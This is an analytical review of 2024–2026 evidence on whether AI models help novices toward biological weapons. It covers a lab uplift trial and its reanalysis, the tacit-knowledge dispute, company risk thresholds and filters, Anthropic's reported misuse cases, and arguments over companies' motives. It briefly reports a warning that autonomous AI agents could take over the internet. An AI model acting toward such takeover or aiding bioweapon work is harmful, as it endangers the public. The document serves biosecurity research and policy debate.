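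The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, reports 16 out of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people appear at every step, as in OpenAI's five tasks, and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

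Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. On the assumptions of their model, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval) and about an 86 percent chance that it is above 1. Pooling makes better use of sparse data, but it assumes that a benefit on one task is evidence of a benefit on the others. The estimate is a reasonable best guess at the size of the effect, but it is weaker evidence than a registered result would have been, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

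From a starting rate of 6.6 percent, a 1.4-fold gain would add fewer than three successes per hundred novices. The same gain would matter more if the starting rate were higher. Five people with almost no experience did complete the core tasks using only the internet, which is also evidence about how hard such work is. But the conditions were generous, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

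The forecasters' median estimate had been a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. After the result, it fell to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked for an estimate in case a later trial found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, and the median rose to 0.7 percent. The forecasters thought such trials informative, but even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled their original estimate of the risk.

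The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum represents leading AI companies, which would welcome a reassuring result, while Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity work and might have expected an alarming one. Hong and colleagues say that neither funder had authority over the design. Like RAND's null result, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field produces only the findings its funders want.

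### Where the novices with AI went wrong

At first the trial seemed to support those who think novices fail for lack of hands-on skill. Drawing on work by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one core task. The task began with choosing the right components from a supplied set and deciding how to combine them, which people could do entirely at a computer.

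In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Since only 12 succeeded, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of those 56 had also requested incorrect components, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the results using what each person did in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 participants with AI | People |
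|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. A faulty plan accounted for 31 of the 65 failures, while 17 followed a workable plan. In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice on such choices. Participants were poorly placed to notice, because judging the advice required the knowledge they were asking for.

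The 41 percent success rate probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with a good plan, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is an upper estimate for one task, and it doesn't show how many would have completed all three.

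The new count also covers only the people with AI. Measuring how much wrong advice reduced the uplift would require the same count for the internet group, whose members had to make the same choices without a model. Hong and colleagues had reported that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the lenient measure that Rodriguez and colleagues found misleading. The reanalysis explains part of why novices with AI failed, but it doesn't show that better advice would have put them well ahead of the internet group.

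Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, a trial with current models could produce a larger effect. This evidence concerns the quality of the models' advice, and nobody has yet tested it with a new group of novices.

Both organisations have a stake in the answer. SecureBio designs tests of dangerous biological knowledge, some of which AI companies use, and such tests matter less if knowledge is not the obstacle. RAND had published Brent and McKelvey's argument that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Nelly Mak, who co-wrote the reanalysis, had also co-written an essay against the "tacit knowledge" barrier nine days before it. These interests are a reason to want an independent check of the notebooks, but the central correction is a matter of counting, since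 someone who requested the right component and then used the wrong one did not have a workable plan.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, sets out SecureBio's case. It argues that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues accept that such expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

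Those who think such skills are within reach cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms. Older work, including the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, instead emphasises the "tricks of the trade" that difficult procedures require. Some knowledge is also spread across a team, and a person working alone with a chatbot cannot easily acquire it.

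The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Of the novices who had only the internet, 55 percent completed the core task with the highest success rate. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor and it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that people can pick up some supposedly tacit skills by watching others. But more than half of those who had a workable plan for the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied failed at it, and very few people completed all three core tasks.

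The figures on degrees also raise a problem for SecureBio's argument. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the basic skills, and those skills are enough, then a chatbot that trains a few more novices adds little to the number who could attempt an attack. Something else would have to explain why attacks are rare, such as a lack of motive or of the expert judgement that the essay sets aside. AI would then be more dangerous as a source of judgement for people with some training than as a teacher of novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can assess the answers.

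The dispute depends most on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. That claim is difficult to settle in public because a researcher would have to describe the route to prove it.

### Why the measurements disagree

A model can outscore most virologists on a test, help novices write better plans and still make little difference in a laboratory. One reason is that experts write the test questions, with the right terms and all the relevant details, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad answer. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

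Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. A survey of only the participants without AI would have suggested that the uplift was large.

Laboratory work also requires success at every step, while a test or a written plan gives credit for each part. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing the whole project is about 8 percent. Now suppose that a chatbot helps in one of these ways:

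- It raises one step from 60 to 80 percent. A test of that step would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but the chance of finishing rises only to about 10 percent. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people per group to detect the change reliably.
- It raises all five steps to 70 percent. The chance of finishing doubles to about 17 percent.
- It raises four steps to 70 percent but gives bad advice on the fifth, which falls to 35 percent. The chance of finishing is still about 8 percent.

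In the last case, AI would show a clear benefit if we counted the steps at which it helped, but none if we counted finished projects. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI got further at most steps, but that wrong advice about which components to use held many of them back in one of the core tasks.

By the same arithmetic, the chance of finishing could rise quickly. If a model corrected its advice on the fifth step alone, and so raised the success rate there from 35 to 70 percent, the chance of finishing would double but test scores would hardly change.

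One of the trial's authors writes for METR that a laboratory trial measures the model and its user together. The same model may provide more help than it did in the trial if people become better at using AI or if someone builds convenient tools on top of it. He adds that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory. The trial tested only novices. It would be harder to study whether AI helps experts design something new, because experts are much harder to recruit and it is harder to agree on what counts as success.

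### Models released in 2026

Companies have continued to test newer models, mostly on written tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two planning trials for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, protocols written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. This is a clear improvement, but a protocol with four critical failures would still not work.

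Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold, while admitting that this was "difficult to say with full confidence". It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher one.

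The second conclusion draws on assessments by biology experts. They gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas, its plans were overoptimistic, and it sometimes supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors than users who did not. The novices had faced the same difficulty a year earlier, which suggests that better models have not removed it. However, the ratings came from a small number of experts and did not compare people with and without the model.

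Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which teams with AI specialists planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise had only five teams and no comparison group without AI, but its results fit the view that people with some training gain a good deal from AI.

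Anthropic released the model in two versions. The general one, Claude Fable 5.1, has filters that block risky biology requests, and the one with looser restrictions is available only to vetted users. Anthropic had first done this in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two months later, it changed Fable 5's filters so that they sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a less capable model, while keeping restrictions on subjects such as virology. The change loosened a restriction, whereas critics of if-then commitments had predicted that restrictions would only tighten. However, Anthropic made the change to stop blocking harmless questions, and it did not change the threshold itself.

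OpenAI's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra were also mixed. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards, using only brief, open-ended prompts. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, according to extracts in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run by itself. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on that test, so a high score would not automatically lead to any precaution.

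A company that treats a threshold as crossed when the evidence is unclear has less reason, once its safeguards are in place, to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections already exist, and may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This is sensible for safety, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the danger is real.

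Laboratory trials could supply that evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four frontier models while it was running. METR's author recommends a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict anything. He also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to build.

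No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. Reflection, the developer of Beam, is in the early stages of running such trials for more capable models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. After seeing Active Site's results, the forecasters predicted a success rate with AI of 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. If the rate without AI stayed at 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to reliably detect even the difference predicted for 2030.

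## Whether the later results changed the debate

After 2024, AI companies began describing their models as more dangerous, while most of their critics kept their earlier positions. Accusations about motives multiplied, but they came to be based on money and commercial interest instead of biology experiments. Policy moved mainly towards screening orders of synthetic DNA, which makes sense whether or not chatbots help attackers.

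### Who changed their minds about the danger

In February 2026, Transformer discussed the Active Site trial alongside the companies' statements and wrote that the companies had "rapidly changed their tune". OpenAI had found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4 in January 2024. In December 2025, it described GPT-5.2, a model more than two years newer, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

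Anthropic's position is harder to follow because it concerns two kinds of user. In 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that tests "clearly showed" the same model was well below the level at which it could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about its current models.

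RAND published a null result in 2024 and a warning at the end of 2025. Brent and McKelvey, who wrote the warning, had not worked on the earlier experiment, so the two publications don't show researchers changing their minds. A RAND report in August 2026 described the danger as potentially catastrophic yet manageable and proposed nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

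The sceptics, including ITIF, the 2024 review team and the blogger 1a3orn, do not appear to have published reassessments. Their conclusions concerned the models and papers of the time, so newer results do not make those conclusions wrong. But ITIF treated the null results as a lesson about regulating too early, and anyone who accepted it would now want to know whether it still holds.

People on both sides could fit the Active Site trial to what they already believed. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer said they remained more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and a trial in which novices gained little gave them no reason to reconsider. SecureBio's researchers, who doubted that hands-on skill was the main barrier, traced many of the failures to bad advice from the models. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk fell after they saw the results,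 which is the clearest evidence that the trial changed anyone's mind.

The period covered by Amodei's 2023 Senate forecast ended by mid-2026. That June, Amodei wrote that the hacking ability of new models had already created serious risks and that biological risks "may soon follow". He still placed the biological danger in the future, which a critic can fairly count against his timing. This does not refute the forecast outright, because it applied only if safeguards were lacking, and Anthropic had added safeguards by then. Three months later, the company treated its newest model as able to help people with basic training make a known weapon, while admitting that it was unsure.

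### Sacks and the turn to money

The most prominent accusations of bad faith after 2024 came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Clark had written an essay arguing that developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. The essay was about control of AI, so a study of biological uplift could hardly have settled the dispute.

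Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, thought Sacks's accusation was convenient for the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. After years of judging corporate claims, he believed that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. This is one journalist's impression, but some of Anthropic's harshest critics shared it. Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears extinction from AI, agreed that the company's employees were sincerely worried but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. If he is right, people can believe in a danger and still profit from how they describe it.

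Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and called the movement "top down". Open Philanthropy replied that AI had both enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

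Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, their politics and their recent economic growth, so the gap cannot show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another problem when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors stress.

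Sacks's two accusations also imply different motives. A company that wants to entrench itself hopes to keep building AI profitably, while a donor who fears extinction may want nobody to build it. Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic partly connects the two accusations, but a critic would still have to say which motive explains a particular warning. The accusations also don't refer to any experiment, so neither a large uplift in the next laboratory trial nor another null result would show whether Anthropic had a commercial strategy.

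The dispute then moved into election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. These donations make it hard to believe that the leading AI companies share a plan to capture their regulators, since Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposing sides. Neither side needed to mention biology to accuse the other of buying policy.

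### Biosecurity measures from outside effective altruism

Sacks himself, with two other officials, signed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and that the government test advanced models for national security risks. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, so the signatories accepted the premise of the 2023 warnings but rejected the restrictions on such models that critics suspected the warnings were meant to justify.

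Biden's executive order would have made federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Trump replaced it with an order that would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal money, but Transformer reported that officials missed the deadline for writing the new framework. In February 2026 nobody in the United States had to screen DNA orders. The Trump administration had also laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services. Cuts of this size are evidence that a government gives pandemics a low priority, if spending on vaccines and disease surveillance counts as a sign that a campaigner takes them seriously.

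That same month Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for plainly harmless material. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging Congress to mandate screening and record-keeping. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress organised the letter. It mentioned "a real possibility" that barriers of knowledge would "meaningfully erode". Fortune's headline turned this into a warning that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons.

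Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Some makers of synthetic DNA also signed the letter, although the law would regulate them. Their support is good evidence that the idea appeals to people with no stake in slowing AI, but weaker evidence of selflessness, because many suppliers already screen voluntarily and a mandate would impose the same cost on competitors who do not. The grounds for suspecting AI companies of wanting rules that burden their rivals apply equally to DNA companies.

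Support for screening is also limited evidence about AI. David Manheim, who leads a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biorisk has nothing to do with AI, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown agreed. A senator could vote for screening whether they believed chatbots help attackers a great deal, a little or not at all. The case for the bill did not depend on the Active Site results, which appeared in the same month.

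Another measure came out of the Covid pandemic. In July 2026, after years of suspicion that the coronavirus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the administration issued a policy restricting experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. That history gave officials a reason to think biology could be dangerous that did not come from effective altruists, though some of them may have first heard about chatbots and bioweapons from people whom Open Philanthropy funded. This independent support makes it less likely that the concern was invented, but it doesn't explain why particular people raised it in 2023.

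The restrictions that critics had feared arrived in 2026, but not because of biological risk. The Trump administration imposed them even though its AI adviser had denounced the "doomers". Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Trump's June order applies to models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

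Amodei had argued for outside testing mainly on biological grounds in 2023, and in 2026 he led with hacking. The change followed the evidence, though it could look as if he kept the policy and changed the reasons for it. Developers had seen their models find and exploit flaws in real software, whereas the evidence of biological danger was still limited to written tests and an inconclusive laboratory trial. He had also named loss of control as a danger in both years, so he did not need a new reason to keep defending his proposal.

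### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. The scientists were all working from regions where the company does not offer its service, and they hid this. Anthropic closed the accounts. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products in this way.

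Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It offered the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers' interest in its models, "not of the imminence" of biological threats. It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not publish how many of the efforts worried it, so readers cannot work out how common such cases are.

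The cases do not measure uplift, because nobody knows how quickly the same scientists would have worked without Claude. In one case, Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, because the company's filters had limited the user to its weakest models. In another, a user produced a complete grant application in about an hour, which suggests that Claude saved a lot of time on paperwork, though not necessarily in the laboratory.

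The people involved were also working scientists. The warnings of 2023 had mostly concerned novices, and the filters on Claude were designed to keep known weapons out of novices' reach. Anthropic says this is why two of the five projects passed through the filters largely unimpeded. Shifting the concern from novices to state-linked experts is legitimate if the evidence has changed, but the claim about experts needs its own support, which trials with untrained volunteers cannot provide.

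Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that one could not determine what relationship, if any, the research described in the report had to a state weapons programme. Military institutes, including American ones, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. Scientists who hide their location may be guarding a secret programme, or may just want the best tools for their careers. Koblentz would look at a scientist's publications, institution and funding to tell the difference, but Anthropic had withheld the names outsiders would need to do this.

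Some accounts left out Anthropic's caution. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist with a popular newsletter, introduced the cases by stating that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm", which Anthropic had expressly declined to say. The rest of her article, republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), is measured, and she stresses that faster access to knowledge does not remove the need for physical laboratory work. But anyone who read only her summary would have believed something the original report does not support, much as readers of policy papers had in 2023.

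In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) quoted other scientists who were unimpressed. Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary biologist at Scripps Research, thought many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening labels. His main worry was that a company had the power to decide "whether they think that type of research should go on" and then shut it down. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the present effect of chatbots on biosecurity to be "modest".

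His objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's proposed solution. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic would then choose which scientists to trust. A developer of open-weight models could not run such a programme. The proposal may be right, but it would favour companies with Anthropic's business model, and outsiders have reason to want someone else to choose the scientists.

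The virologist Angela Rasmussen alleged the opposite pretext, that AI companies were raising biorisk in "an attempt at evading regulation". She wrote that "AI people want you to worry about imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody would examine the safety of their own products.

Rasmussen (2026) developed the idea in a satire, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*. Fictional virus laboratories, standing for AI companies, repeatedly let dangerous creations escape, boast about how powerful those creations are, and continue to regulate themselves. She points out that real virologists must obey institutional, national and sometimes international rules. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for publishing but confirmed part of her complaint, noting that no US policy required developers to assess advanced models for biological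 risks. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* likewise describes safeguards on models as mostly voluntary.

The June letter to Congress fits Rasmussen's theory better than the older theory. In it, three AI executives asked for a law that would bind DNA suppliers but not their own companies. That request makes more sense if they wanted to direct attention elsewhere than if they were using biology to get AI restricted. But two days after Anthropic published its five cases, Amodei asked for regulation of his own industry. Rasmussen could answer that he expected to help write the rules, but to defend the charge of evasion, she would have to show that his proposals were weak.

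### Extinction as the stated reason

Within a few days that September, news outlets widely reported the fears of existential risk that biorisk had supposedly concealed. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, said there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and that "Most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

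On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He warned that within six to twelve months a group of autonomous AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide safety standards and international coordination. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the biology cases "added fuel" to the debate over slowing AI. However, Amodei's argument did not depend on them.

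Opponents responded directly to the fear of extinction. Perry Metzger chairs the Alliance for the Future, a group that wants limits on AI regulation. He told The Nightly (*Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade*, 2026) that the threats were implausible and that those who warned of them were "nuts", which suggests he thought they were sincere. Trump telephoned a technology conference on 14 September and dismissed talk of runaway AI as a hoax.

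Some writers now suspected the motives behind warnings of extinction, as critics had earlier suspected the motives behind warnings of biological risk. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. Honigsbaum mentioned the view that they help companies justify enormous investments before selling shares to the public. Jetelina asked whether the warnings were a ploy to raise a company's valuation or a distraction from its use of natural resources, and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle". Honigsbaum and Jetelina then discussed the biological danger on its merits, which is sensible when one cannot establish the motive.

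In *The Big Whine*, the economist Baker (2026) proposed a test of sincerity, arguing that an AI company that believes its own warnings should shut down, just as a fertiliser company should stop making a product it discovers could kill millions of people. The comparison is flawed because the fertiliser would disappear from the market, while an AI company that closed would leave its rivals to continue. Amodei proposed that everyone slow down together. Still, Baker is right to look for actions that require some sacrifice, since they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. For example, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training in response to recent incidents and their employees' concerns.

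Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to sell shares to the public. This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive with a large financial interest is a poor choice to write the rules.

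Huxiu's Chinese commentary *五个男人的一台"AI末日"戏* ("Five Men in an 'AI Doomsday' Play", 2026) attributes a selfish motive to each man. According to Huxiu, Amodei wanted a reputation for safety before Anthropic's share sale, while Altman needed an excuse to delay OpenAI's. Musk was behind and would gain if the leaders slowed down, Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a slowdown because he sold the chips, and Trump was thinking about an election. Each explanation is plausible, but if a warning can be explained either by a planned share sale or by the wish to avoid one, financial interest can't be used to distinguish a sincere warning from a false one. Huxiu's evidence is stronger when it concerns conduct, such as OpenAI's removal of a reference to safety from its statement of purpose.

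Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the fullest reply in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He distinguished the accusation that companies were advertising their products from those that they were distracting the public or seeking favourable regulation. He answered that researchers outside the companies were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. Some people had also given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

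Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he could not have been advertising a product or seeking rules to protect one. The record is a strong answer to the commercial charge.

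The record of Amodei's earlier views is a much weaker answer to the charge that biology was a pretext, because that charge assumes that people like him sincerely feared extinction. Showing that he had feared it for ten years before he testified about biological weapons confirms that assumption. The record does undermine the idea that he had kept the fear secret, since anyone could have read his views.

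In 2026, advocates who want AI slowed can tell Congress and the newspapers that it may kill everyone, so they have little need to use pandemics as a pretext. They could still emphasize biology strategically to audiences that dismiss the fear of extinction, but in the clearest recent example, the June letter, the executives cited biology to ask for a DNA screening law. That law would do nothing to slow AI, so it is hard to see what concern other than biology the request could have served.

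Candour about existential risk in 2026 is weaker evidence of people's motives in 2023. By September 2026 speaking openly had become easier, because thousands of colleagues and several famous scientists were saying the same thing. Someone who had stressed biology for tactical reasons in 2023 would have had little reason to continue, and so would be hard to distinguish from someone who had always spoken plainly about both dangers.
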